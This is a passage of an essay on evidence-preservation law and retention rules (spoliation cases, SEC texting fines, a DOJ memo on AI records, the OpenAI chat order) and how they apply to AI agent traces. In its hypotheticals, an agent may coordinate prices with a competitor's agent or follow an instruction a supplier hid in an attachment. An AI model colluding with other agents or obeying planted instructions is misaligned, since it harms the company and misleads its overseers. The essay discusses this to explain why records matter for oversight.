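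This was a harsher result than Noland's, although Noland's team had arguably acted more deliberately. The FTC had asked only for an adverse inference, while WeRide asked the judge to end the case. WeRide also no longer had the evidence it needed to prove its central claim. Its expert concluded that the code AllRide handed over could not do what AllRide's own engineer had described. Davila did not find that this code was fake, but he thought no jury could decide whether it was without AllRide's emails from that autumn, including weekly reports in which engineers listed the files they had worked on. AllRide offered the code's change logs instead, but he rejected them because they came from the code in dispute. A deployer that lost an agent trace and offered the agent's own summary of the run could meet the same objection.

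Davila based the sanction on both Rule 37(e) and Rule 37(b), which lets a judge punish a party for disobeying a court order. Ambrose (2020) reported in *Autonomous Vehicle Competitors Resolve Trade Secrets Case Colored by Staggering Spoliation* that WeRide later dropped its claims under a confidential settlement.

AllRide's system deleted emails after 90 days, and Davila noted that those from October would have survived if the company had switched off the deletion when the litigation began. Under Datadog's 15-day default for agent traces, most of them would have been gone before WeRide sued. WeRide would have had just as little evidence, but AllRide would have been less to blame for the loss.

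### What the Uber jury could hear

Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had taken its self-driving secrets to Otto, a start-up that Uber then bought. Uber employees had used Wickr, an app for disappearing messages. Fortune (2017) reported testimony by Richard Jacobs, a security analyst whom Uber had fired that April. He said Uber had trained up to dozens of employees to use such systems so that their conversations could not surface in "anticipated litigation". Jacobs was not neutral, since he had sent Uber a demand letter and received a settlement. But two officials still at Uber confirmed that several teams and Levandowski had used Wickr.

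In *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2018), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided what to do with this evidence a few days before the trial. He found that Uber's duty to preserve had begun in January 2016, more than a year before the lawsuit, when it started the process of buying Otto. Uber had hired litigation lawyers, and the deal's term sheet covered "super duper litigation" by Waymo. Uber had also tried to withhold documents on the ground that it foresaw the lawsuit. When Waymo accused it of destroying evidence, Uber said it had not foreseen one, which Alsup called "a performance deserving of an Academy Award".

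According to Fortune, Uber began paying for a business version of Wickr in October 2016, nine months after the date Alsup chose. It is unclear when employees first used the app. Uber had also failed to preserve hundreds of text messages among Levandowski, then-chief executive Travis Kalanick and two others.

Alsup let Waymo tell the jury that Uber used disappearing messages, because this might explain why Waymo had not found more evidence of theft. He would not let Waymo use it to vilify Uber, and he warned that the trial was not about whether Uber was "an evil corporation". He also excluded evidence that Uber had considered a policy of keeping "the smallest amount of required data", because Uber never adopted the policy and he saw no connection between it and the claims.

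In reply, Uber could argue that disappearing messages showed no wrongdoing and point out that Waymo used them too. Alsup had taken the same approach in a dispute over legal privilege, where if Waymo told the jury about Uber's failed attempts to withhold documents, Uber could mention Waymo's "for fairness and balance". This seems right for the messages as well. Waymo wanted jurors to suspect that Uber chose Wickr to hide something, and that suspicion weakens if Waymo also used disappearing messages for everyday work. Waymo is a sister company of Google, whose chats disappeared after 24 hours by default.

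But Waymo's habits could not excuse Uber for losing messages once it had a duty to keep them. Alsup saw "considerable ground" for Waymo to argue that Uber had acted with intent. He put off deciding that question, and whether to allow an adverse inference from the lost evidence, until Waymo had presented its case, partly because Waymo had not shown how it would prove the facts with admissible evidence. The companies settled during the trial in February 2018, before he ruled on intent.

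Wynter Deagle, a trial lawyer who had co-written a paper on the subject, told BuzzFeed News that Alsup could have ruled that using disappearing-message apps was spoliation, but did not (*The Legal Consequences Of Sending Disappearing Messages At Work*). His order left Waymo to persuade the jury that the missing messages mattered.

### A 30-day phone setting

In August 2021, Nathaniel Lockridge left Safelite, which repairs car windows, for a competitor and began recruiting his former colleagues. Safelite sent him a letter on August 27 threatening to sue, and it sued on September 13. His phone deleted text messages after 30 days, and he left that setting on until February 3, 2022, so he lost every text from before January 4.

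According to the law firm Sidley, Judge Sarah Morrison ruled that Lockridge's duty to preserve his texts began with the August letter. The letter did not tell him to keep anything, according to ACEDS's *How the Default Settings for the Deletion of Text Messages*, but its explicit threat of a lawsuit was enough to create the duty. When Lockridge objected that he was a layman, Morrison answered that inexperience can affect which steps are reasonable, but not whether the duty exists. If he had changed the deletion setting when the letter arrived, he would have kept his texts from late July onward.

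In October his lawyer had told him to keep relevant communications, but had not put the instruction in writing. eDiscovery Today's *Negligence in Failing to Preserve Text Messages Leads to Sanctions* (2024) quotes Morrison's view that a hold which does not tell people to turn off automatic deletion "is not much of a litigation hold".

Lockridge said he had not known about the setting. Morrison did not believe that an experienced businessman could use a phone for four years without noticing that his texts disappeared after 30 days. She still found only negligence. Even if he knew about the setting, he could have neglected to change it without meaning to deprive his opponent of evidence. It probably also helped him that he had not changed anything after the dispute began, so the timing of the setting was not evidence of his motives.

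Morrison awarded Safelite its legal fees and let both sides tell the jury about the duty to preserve evidence and the lost texts, and argue about what to infer. She called this a "permissive adverse-inference instruction", which is confusing because Rule 37(e) reserves such instructions for intentional loss. Under the sanction she described, the lawyers would make the arguments and she would not tell jurors that they could hold the missing texts against Lockridge, though jurors might not notice much difference.

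### How timing and knowledge affect the penalty

These rulings depend partly on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the dispute. They also depend on what the person actually knew about the deletion and meant to do. People rarely admit to destroying evidence on purpose, so judges often have to infer intent from the order of events.

Courts usually refuse the heaviest sanctions when nothing suggests that a person lost evidence on purpose, even if the person was careless. Cozen O'Connor's *Order's Up* (2023) describes a cook who sued over his wages and almost a year later lost his text messages when somebody stole his phone, which he had not backed up. The judge found no intent and imposed no sanctions. Losing evidence without intent can still be expensive, however. eDiscovery Today's *Text Message Spoliation* (2024) covers a case in which Judge Grimberg refused an adverse inference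 but made the party that lost the texts pay legal fees and denied its request to win without a trial.

Plaintiffs face the same test. Everlaw's *Spoliation of Text Messages and Mobile Data* describes a case in which a trial court dismissed a former waitress's employment suit because she had intentionally deleted text messages. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2024.

Generally, using a disappearing-message app is not misconduct in itself, and the penalty depends on when people let messages disappear and what they knew at the time. But these two factors don't determine the exact sanction. AllRide lost its whole case even though its deletion was less brazen than Noland's, because the lost emails were central and it had disobeyed an injunction.

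The same reasoning would apply to an organization that changes how it stores agent traces. Suppose a hospital arranges zero data retention with its AI provider to protect patients' records, and a year later a patient threatens to sue over something an agent did. The arrangement would not suggest wrongdoing, although the hospital would have to preserve any traces it still held. If the hospital instead made the arrangement in the week after the threat, it would have to explain the timing, as Noland did. His story about hackers failed largely because no document from that month supported it. An organization that shortens its retention window for privacy or cost would therefore do well to record the reason at the time.

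## Fines on Wall Street firms for messages they did not keep

Google and Noland were generally free to delete messages until they should have foreseen a lawsuit. US securities firms, by contrast, must keep business messages for years whether or not anyone is suing them, and a firm that fails to do so has broken the law even if the messages were harmless. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024), which regulates US securities markets, reported that it had charged more than 100 firms over such failures since December 2021 and obtained more than $2 billion in penalties. Typically, employees had been texting about work on their own phones.

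### A duty that exists without a dispute

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 covers broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, they must keep some records for at least six years and others for at least three, with the first two years "in an easily accessible place". The three-year group includes messages that the firm sends or receives about its "business as such". Investment advisers must keep theirs for five years, according to SIFMA's *Communications Retention Rules*, a page from the securities industry's main trade association. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, requires a firm to keep its records of a swap, a common type of derivative, until the contract ends and for at least five more years, according to the eCFR.

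A firm can violate Rule 17a-4 even if no lawsuit was foreseeable, it took reasonable steps to keep its messages and it meant no harm, all of which would count in its favor under Rule 37(e). The SEC's order *In the Matter of Qatalyst Partners LP* (2024) found that a broker-dealer had violated the rule by not keeping its employees' texts, even though it collected them from the employees' phones and gave evidence of them to the regulator. Recovering the texts might have been enough in a lawsuit.

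The SEC also called the violation willful, meaning only that the firm knew what it was doing. It did not claim that Qatalyst had tried to hide anything, and the order does not mention any investigation that the missing texts hindered.

In most of these cases, the messages were on employees' phones and never reached the firm's archive, so no deletion setting like Google's was involved. Rule 17a-4 covers that failure too, because it requires firms to keep records, not just to avoid destroying them. If a similar rule covered agent traces, a company whose software never stored them would be in the same position as one that deleted them after a day.

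### The cases from 2021 to 2025

The first large case, against JPMorgan, came to light because someone outside the bank had kept copies of its traders' messages. While investigating some of JPMorgan's trading, the CFTC (2021) subpoenaed certain communications. It then learned from messages supplied by a third party that JPMorgan traders had been using personal texts and WhatsApp, and that its subpoenas covered some of those messages. When CFTC staff raised this, the bank said it knew the practice was widespread and longstanding. The practice dated back to at least July 2015, and JPMorgan had failed to keep thousands of business messages.

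In December 2021, JPMorgan admitted the facts of its recordkeeping failures and agreed to pay $75 million to the CFTC and $125 million to the SEC. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021) describes managing directors who used their own phones for business even though they were responsible for enforcing the bank's policy. JPMorgan received subpoenas and requests in numerous SEC investigations but frequently did not search those phones. It acknowledged that SEC staff had lost access to evidence for long periods, and in some instances permanently.

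The SEC opened more investigations and invited other firms to come forward. In September 2022, 16 firms admitted similar failures and agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion, according to the SEC (2022). Eight of them, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, paid $125 million each. The firms had gathered messages from the phones of a sample of bankers and traders, and the SEC found the practice at every firm, among senior executives and junior staff. The CFTC imposed another $710 million on affiliates of the same institutions on the day of the SEC settlements, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC And CFTC Orders Concerning Electronic Communications*.

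Later rounds brought in less money. The total in August 2024 was $392.75 million from 26 firms, according to Baker and Dikkers's *SEC Enforcement of Off-Channel Communications Continues* (2024). In January 2025, 12 firms agreed to pay $63.1 million, according to the SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025). The average penalty fell from about $70 million in September 2022 to about $5 million in January 2025, although the firms differed in size and type of business.

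Firms that reported themselves paid much less. In the January round, PJT Partners reported itself and paid $600,000, while the next smallest penalty was $4 million. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties* (2024) covers a September 2024 round in which 11 firms paid a total of $88.2 million and Qatalyst, which had reported itself, paid nothing. Regulators have good reason to offer this discount, because they cannot easily notice a message that a firm never kept. JPMorgan's practice had gone on for years before a third party's copies exposed it.

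### Whether firms can comply

Qatalyst had tried hard to follow the rule. It had warned employees against unapproved messaging since 2008. In 2017 it gave them a texting service that kept business messages, and in 2020 it began requiring them to have company phones. It reviewed random samples of messages, and over about a decade it fined or censured at least 17 people. A small number of employees, including senior leaders, still texted about business on their own devices. The SEC censured the firm for failing to monitor its staff well enough to ensure that its policies "were always being followed".

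Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected to the word "always". They wrote that the order "equates reasonableness with perfection" and that even well-intentioned firms could face enforcement "time and again". They also asked whether the rules should cover texts that have replaced "oral chatter", and how firms could monitor personal phones without violating employees' privacy. Radical Compliance's *Another Take on Messaging Apps* quotes their statement. Private Equity Law Report's *SEC and CFTC Commissioners Call Out Impossible Standards and Ulterior Motives* reports criticism from within the CFTC as well.

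I think most readers of the order would agree that Peirce and Uyeda were right about Qatalyst, because it is hard to name another step Qatalyst could have taken that would have stopped every text.

Their objection is weaker in JPMorgan's case, where the supervisors ignored the policy themselves. The campaign also seems to have pushed firms to put more effort into keeping records, as Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues.

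Between 2021 and 2024, 77 member firms of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, settled with the SEC. *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*, by FINRA executives Cook and Ruppert, explains that these settlements disqualified each firm from membership unless it applied to stay and accepted a plan of heightened supervision. Besides paying fines, the firms had to hire independent consultants to review how they kept messages.

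### The SEC's change of course

The January 2025 settlements dropped most of these extra burdens, and firms that had settled earlier asked for the same terms. The SEC refused 16 such requests in April 2025, with Peirce dissenting, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Denies Motion to Amend and Stay Settled Orders Over Off-Channel Communications*. It later turned down Perella Weinberg and Kroll, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Requests to Modify More Texting Settlements* (2025). FINRA could not change the SEC's orders, but it decided to reduce its own supervision plans to little more than checking that firms had done what the SEC required.

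Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in 2025, has said of the campaign, "That's not how a regulator should have acted," a remark quoted in Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The rule remains in force, however, and as that title indicates, a firm or person who contests such a charge can still fail to get it dismissed.

The industry wants the SEC to rewrite its retention rule. In its *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025), the trade association SIFMA asked for a clearer and narrower definition of what firms must keep. It also asked for a safe harbor, so that a firm with reasonable policies would not automatically be liable when an employee evades them. ICI, the fund industry's association, made a similar request in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) and called the earlier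 penalties "vastly disproportionate".

The SEC put two recordkeeping proposals on its spring 2026 agenda and labeled both "deregulatory". One would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* notes that the phrase has been in the recordkeeping rule since 1961 without a definition. The SEC scheduled both proposals for October 2026 but does not appear to have published either by early December.

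### Whether AI prompts and agent traces count

Retention rules apply most clearly to messages that an agent sends to customers. In *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, Plyler (2025) writes that FINRA's retention requirements apply to AI-generated content, including chatbot outputs, and that the content's category depends on who receives it. If a broker's AI agent emails a client about a fund, the firm should therefore expect to keep the email as if an employee had written it.

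The rest of the trace is harder to classify. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (July 2026) reported that neither the SEC nor FINRA had said whether a prompt or its output is a record under the rules. It also cited a June survey in which 51% of banks said they were piloting AI agents.

Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, find compelling arguments on both sides of whether firms must keep prompts. A prompt may be just a software command, like a spreadsheet formula, but it may also work like an internal memo. The memo comparison fits agents better. A manager who tells an agent to email 50 clients about a fund is giving an instruction that she might once have emailed to an assistant, and the firm would have had to keep that email. An instruction from an agent to its sub-agent is further from what the rule's drafters had in mind, because no person sends or receives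 it.

FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report in December. Some commentators read it as requiring firms to keep prompts. Archive Intel, a company that sells archiving software, traces that reading to one sentence, in which FINRA wrote that firms "may want to consider" monitoring their AI tools, which "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting". Archive Intel concludes that this is not a recordkeeping requirement, although such a requirement could help it sell its software. FINRA's *GenAI* also suggests that firms consider "how to track agent actions and decisions", again as a matter of supervision, but does not specify how long to keep the records.

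The CFTC's rules may already go further. They define records to include electronic data describing "how and when" a firm created or changed a required record. Read broadly, this could include the part of an agent's trace that shows how it prepared the record of a swap. But the provision is more naturally read as covering file histories, and a firm could reasonably argue that it does not extend to an agent's reasoning text.

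SIFMA, a securities industry group, has asked the SEC to exempt AI-generated meeting transcripts from its record-keeping rules, according to The Daily Upside's *Should the SEC Ease the Communications Rule?*. One argument for the exemption is that meetings used to leave no transcript, so a firm that adopts a note-taking tool would take on a new duty. This argument is much weaker for an agent that places orders or moves money, because its trace may be the only detailed account of why it acted.

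Until regulators decide, Diamond and Sheridan advise cautious firms to limit business use of AI to approved platforms that keep prompts and outputs. An employee who pastes a client's portfolio into a personal chatbot account would leave the same gap in the firm's records as one who texts the client on WhatsApp.

### A fixed duty compared with one that starts with a dispute

Suppose a broker's AI agent misstates a fee in an email, and the client notices 14 months later. If the firm had only the duty to preserve, it could lawfully have deleted both the email and the trace long before the complaint. Rule 17a-4 requires the firm to keep the email for a fixed period, however long the client takes to notice the error, so the firm must still have it. If the rule also covered traces, an investigator could find out whether the agent had read an outdated price list or received a wrong instruction.

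Rule 17a-4 also leaves firms less room to avoid liability by timing when they stop keeping messages. A broker-dealer that switched to Signal as Noland's team did would have violated the rule with the first business message it failed to keep, regardless of when it foresaw a lawsuit or why it changed apps.

In exchange, firms have to store and protect many messages that nobody will ever need. When a firm faces penalties for keeping too little and cannot tell which messages count as business, its safest choice is to keep nearly everything and watch its employees' phones. A duty to keep records that starts when a dispute arises avoids most of this burden, because it applies only to the few records that bear on the dispute.

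Qatalyst could not stop its bankers from using their own phones, but a company can configure an approved agent to save every run, so the complaint that perfect capture is impossible is much weaker for agents. But one trace can contain whole client files, which makes three years of traces far more sensitive than three years of texts. A fixed retention period for traces can be much shorter than Wall Street's. The EU has set a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk AI systems, and even that is about 12 times as long as Datadog's 15-day default.

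## What US prosecutors ask about chat apps and AI records

Most US companies are not securities firms, and no general rule sets how long they must keep chats or agent traces. But if a company comes under criminal investigation, federal prosecutors examine its compliance program, meaning what it did to prevent and detect wrongdoing. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider how the company preserves business messages as part of that examination. In December 2026 it told them to also consider records of what AI systems did.

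The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists the questions that Criminal Division prosecutors use to assess a company's compliance program. According to its introduction, they judge the program as it stood at the time of the offense and again when they decide whether to bring charges. Their judgment can also affect the size of a fine and whether the company must accept an outside monitor. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the document as much a guide for corporations as for prosecutors.

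### From chat apps to AI

The questions about messages developed from a memorandum that Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, issued in September 2022. She told prosecutors to consider whether a company had effective policies for preserving business messages on personal devices and third-party messaging apps, according to Goff's *New DOJ Guidance on Personal Devices and Third-Party Messaging Applications*.

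In March 2023 the Criminal Division turned this instruction into detailed questions. It told prosecutors to find out which apps employees used for business, what deletion settings each app offered, and why the company had allowed those settings. It also told them to ask whether disappearing messages had hampered the company's own investigations or its answers to the government. A company could still allow such apps if it had a good explanation. Kenneth Polite, who headed the division, warned that a company's answers about missing messages could affect the settlement prosecutors offered. He said prosecutors would also ask about privacy laws that applied to the messages.

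In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the department's Antitrust Division revised the standard letters and document demands they send to companies under investigation to expressly cover workplace chat tools and ephemeral messaging. The duty to preserve already applied to such messages, but the new wording meant that a company that received a letter and left automatic deletion on would find it hard to claim it had thought chats were exempt. The letters help only once an investigation has begun, while the Criminal Division's questions also cover settings that a company chose years earlier.

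The division added questions about AI in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* quotes Nicole Argentieri, who then led the division, naming "false approvals and documentation generated by AI" as one danger. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, prosecutors would ask how a company assessed AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, and how quickly it could detect and correct a bad decision by an AI system.

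These questions were about control, and a company could have answered most of them without storing any prompts. The questions about deletion settings were in a separate part of the document and dealt with messages between people, and neither part clearly covered agent traces.

### Why official documents say "Super Intelligence"

The 2026 memorandum filled that gap, but it uses a different name for the technology. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies now use the new term wherever the law permits. Goudsward (2026) reported in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the Justice Department told its staff a week later to do the same, even in court filings when appropriate.

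The memorandum also covers ordinary software, although the new name, SI, suggests machines far beyond human ability. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the department tied SI to the existing statutory definition of AI in a footnote. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. An agent that sends out invoices qualifies. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also notes that the order left legal definitions unchanged for now.

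The department worked on the guidance with its Super Intelligence Task Force. The department had set up this group by early November to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### What the December 2026 memorandum tells prosecutors

Attorney General Todd Blanche issued the nine-page memorandum on December 3, 2026, to the heads of all the department's components and to the US attorneys, who lead federal prosecutions around the country. The fifth of its six principles deals with records.

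Blanche began with criminal liability. "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense," he wrote. An agent's unexpected behavior does not by itself make anyone guilty of a crime, but a company cannot escape the law by giving a task to an agent. Prosecutors still look for responsible people who took part in the crime with the state of mind that the offense requires. For some offenses, willful blindness (deliberately avoiding learning the truth) is enough. Blanche added in a footnote that the department can also bring civil cases, for example under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government.

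He also said that, under most statutes, finding a company's controls deficient does not establish criminal intent. The Bank Secrecy Act is one of the few exceptions because it requires banks to run programs against money laundering. Blanche wrote that prosecutors "may credit a risk-based program" that gave AI enough attention and resources, even if it failed to prevent misconduct (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). This is more forgiving than the SEC was with Qatalyst.

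The third principle repeats three questions from the department's manual for prosecutors: whether the company's program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. The fourth says that when a company delegates work to AI, prosecutors should examine what the company permitted, who was responsible for oversight, and whether the controls suited the risks of the task. A company can't satisfy prosecutors just by restricting an agent's technical permissions and instructing it to "follow the law".

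Blanche told prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's files "permit a reliable account" of the human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions surrounding its use of AI, and of what the system did. A company would have only part of that account if it saved every tool call but could not say who gave the agent its task, or if it kept careful approval forms but no record of the run.

One of his sample questions is whether independent personnel can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies. "Independent" presumably means people who did not build or operate the agent. To connect the records, they would need a shared identifier or at least accurate timestamps. They would also need the outside companies to cooperate, which the deployer can arrange in its contracts. A company could test this by asking an auditor to reconstruct a run from three months ago.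 Under the default retention windows of Datadog and the main model providers, much of the evidence for that run would be gone.

Blanche also suggested asking whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Google could have done so by changing a setting, but some agent software gives the deployer no such setting. A company that relied on OpenClaw's runtime logs, for example, would have to copy them somewhere else every day.

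Prosecutors will also look at how a company's managers learn of incidents and respond to them. According to Smalley, Blanche wrote that detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it "can strongly support" a finding that the program worked. A company that wants this credit needs the trace to learn what its agent did and report it to the government.

### What the memorandum does not require

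Blanche said that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure, technology, testing method or compliance structure, so it doesn't set how long records must be kept. An ordinary company that stores no agent traces has not broken the law for that reason alone, unlike a broker-dealer that fails to keep its texts. But if the department is already investigating the company over something else, that choice affects how prosecutors judge its compliance program.

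Blanche also wrote that the department would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, and the task force may revise the guidance as the technology changes. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said the guidance was meant to encourage companies to adopt AI safely and to give them "predictability" (Department of Justice, 2026). But nobody has yet applied its reasonableness test to a real case, so companies may still find outcomes hard to predict.

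### When zero data retention is a reasonable choice

Blanche said prosecutors should examine choices such as zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or outputs. They should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the company's use of AI, and whether the company kept other evidence.

This goes further than Rule 37(e), which does not apply to records lost before the duty to preserve them began. Prosecutors using the new guidance can consider an arrangement the company made long before anyone foresaw a dispute. They cannot punish the company for that arrangement alone, but they could be somewhat less lenient if the company explains it poorly.

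Whether zero data retention is reasonable should depend on what the agent can do. If a hospital uses AI to draft appointment letters and a clerk checks each one before sending it, zero data retention looks sensible. The hospital keeps the letters in its own files, a mistake would usually do little harm, and the provider doesn't need to hold patients' details. Zero data retention would be much harder to defend for an agent that can spend $2 million without approval, if the company kept no records of its own.

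The reason for the choice could matter even more than the risk. If a manager suspected that a pricing agent was coordinating with a competitor's agent and switched off its traces to avoid finding out, prosecutors might treat that as evidence of willful blindness. That argument would be harder to make if the manager had switched off traces when the agent was launched, to protect customers' data.

### An order booked overnight

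Robinson gives the example of an agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight without any employee input. Suppose the new price was unusually high, and eight months later the department investigates whether the purchasing manager took bribes from the supplier. Suppose also that the company had zero data retention with its model provider, and that its monitoring vendor deleted its copy of the trace after 15 days.

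Much of the account could still come from ordinary business records:

| What prosecutors need to know | Records that could still show it |
|---|---|
| What people told the agent to do | The manager's written request and saved versions of the agent's standing instructions |
| What people decided | The agent's spending limit and permissions, with the names of those who approved them |
| What warnings people received | Alerts about unusual prices, and a log of who read or dismissed them |
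| What people did afterward | Emails, later changes to the contract and payments to the supplier |
| What the agent did | The contract's version history, both copies of the email, the order and the access log for the agent's account |

These records could show when the price changed, by how much and through which account. The supplier's copy of the email would be especially useful because the company could not have altered it. If the standing instructions had no spending limit and staff had dismissed two price alerts, prosecutors would also learn a lot about the company's controls without seeing the trace.

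They would have more trouble working out why the agent accepted the price. It might have misread a table, used an outdated price list or followed an instruction that the supplier had hidden in an attachment. The manager might also have typed a request into the agent's chat window, which might have been recorded only in the trace. The order and the email could be identical in every case, although only the last would implicate the manager.

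This gap could also hurt an honest manager. The complete trace would have been the best proof that nobody told the agent to overpay. Prosecutors would still have to prove the bribery with other evidence, but the company would find it harder to clear its employee or to show that it had understood and fixed the fault.

The company could have avoided most of this while keeping zero data retention with its provider. Its own software could have saved the instructions, the model's outputs and each tool call, and kept them for a year with access limited to a few investigators. For long documents that the agent read, the software could have stored a reference to the exact version in the company's files instead of another copy. Prosecutors would then have little reason to call zero data retention unreasonable.

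If a buyer had questioned the price the next morning, the company could have exported the monitoring vendor's trace two weeks before it was deleted, canceled the order and reported what it found. Even after losing the trace, the company could start saving its agents' runs before prosecutors decided whether to bring charges. Prosecutors would take that into account, because they assess its compliance program at that point as well as at the time of the offense.

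### Early reactions and the conflict with privacy law

In the first two days after the memorandum, commentators disagreed about how much it changes. Smalley wrote that it appeared to be a reminder of existing law, from an administration facing criticism for its hands-off approach to AI. The title of *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026), from the trade publication Compliance Week, suggests something closer to a standard. Both could turn out to be right, because companies have no legal duty to follow the guidance, but their lawyers will probably turn its questions into checklists, as they did with the earlier questions.

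Andrew Weissmann, who led the department's Fraud Section when it published the first version of the compliance questions in 2017, doubted that the department would apply the guidance evenly. He accused it of sparing the chipmaker Nvidia. He objected to Blanche's statement that he had no reason to think Nvidia was anything but a "good corporate citizen", because the department had no completed or publicly known investigation of the company. His complaint was about favoritism rather than traces, but a company that doubts prosecutors will ever ask for its records has less reason to pay to store them.

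It is also unclear how prosecutors will treat companies that deleted traces to comply with privacy law, which Robinson lists among the things to watch. Before AI agents, a critic raised a similar objection to the department's messaging guidance in a list published by Corporate Compliance Insights. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets companies keep records about people only when needed. The critic argued that a company that kept so many messages would have no legal defense, because no law required it to keep them. The 2026 memorandum is open to the same criticism. Blanche wrote that it creates no obligations, so a company accused in Europe of keeping traces too long could hardly cite it as a legal duty.

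Privacy rules do not justify deleting everything. A company may have a legitimate need to investigate its agents' mistakes, and it can often do so without storing everything the agent read. For example, it might delete customers' names after 30 days and keep the tool calls for a year. The case is harder when US prosecutors want a trace that European law required the company to delete. Prosecutors applying a reasonableness test could accept that explanation, and Polite's promise in 2023 to ask about privacy laws suggests that they would at least hear it. They would have good reason to doubt it if the company had deleted its agents' traces to protect customers' privacy but kept the same customers' data for marketing.

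## The court order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

By the time judges looked into the conduct of Google, Noland and AllRide, the messages were gone. A New York court intervened earlier in OpenAI's case. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, who handles pretrial disputes for a district judge, ordered the company to keep all ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order lasted about four and a half months and affected millions of people who were not involved in the lawsuit. It led to the fullest public argument so far about whether AI records should be kept in case someone needs them.

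### Why the judge stepped in

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that training on the articles is fair use, an exception in copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. The news publishers also allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, and stored chats are the most direct evidence of how often that happens.

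In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting some of those chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats users wanted deleted, and she asked for the legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

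In her *Order* of May 13, Wang (2025) noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would set aside any of this data without a court order, and that the publishers' latest letter suggested the volume of deleted chats was significant. She ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

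Two days later, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It said it had kept tens of billions of conversations, so the relatively few it deleted could not add much. That argument depends on people deleting chats at random, and Wang had already offered a reason to think they don't. A user who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence, so a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying. She turned OpenAI down in a second *Order* (2025) on May 16 but invited it to propose limits or a way to test whether deleted chats differed from the others.

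Stein upheld the order on June 26. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The inference is plausible, but it's weak grounds for keeping everyone's deleted chats, since people also delete chats about an illness or a divorce. Comparing a modest sample of deleted chats with a sample of retained ones, as Wang had more or less suggested, could have settled the question with much less burden on users.

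### Who was exempt, and how the order ended

The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, the versions for large organizations and universities. Companies that ran agents through the ordinary API could therefore no longer assume that OpenAI would delete their prompts and outputs after 30 days.

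API customers with zero data retention were exempt because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve, and Wang did not order it to start recording. A preservation order like this can stop a deployer from deleting traces, but it does little if the agent leaves no traces to preserve.

The order may also encourage customers to leave fewer records. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, predicted that paying API customers might switch to providers whose retention policies no court had overridden. Customers could get much the same protection by arranging zero data retention with OpenAI. If they did, the order would have reduced the evidence available in later disputes.

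At a May 27 hearing, Wang repeatedly assured OpenAI that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever" (Bloomberg, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025). OpenAI put the chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

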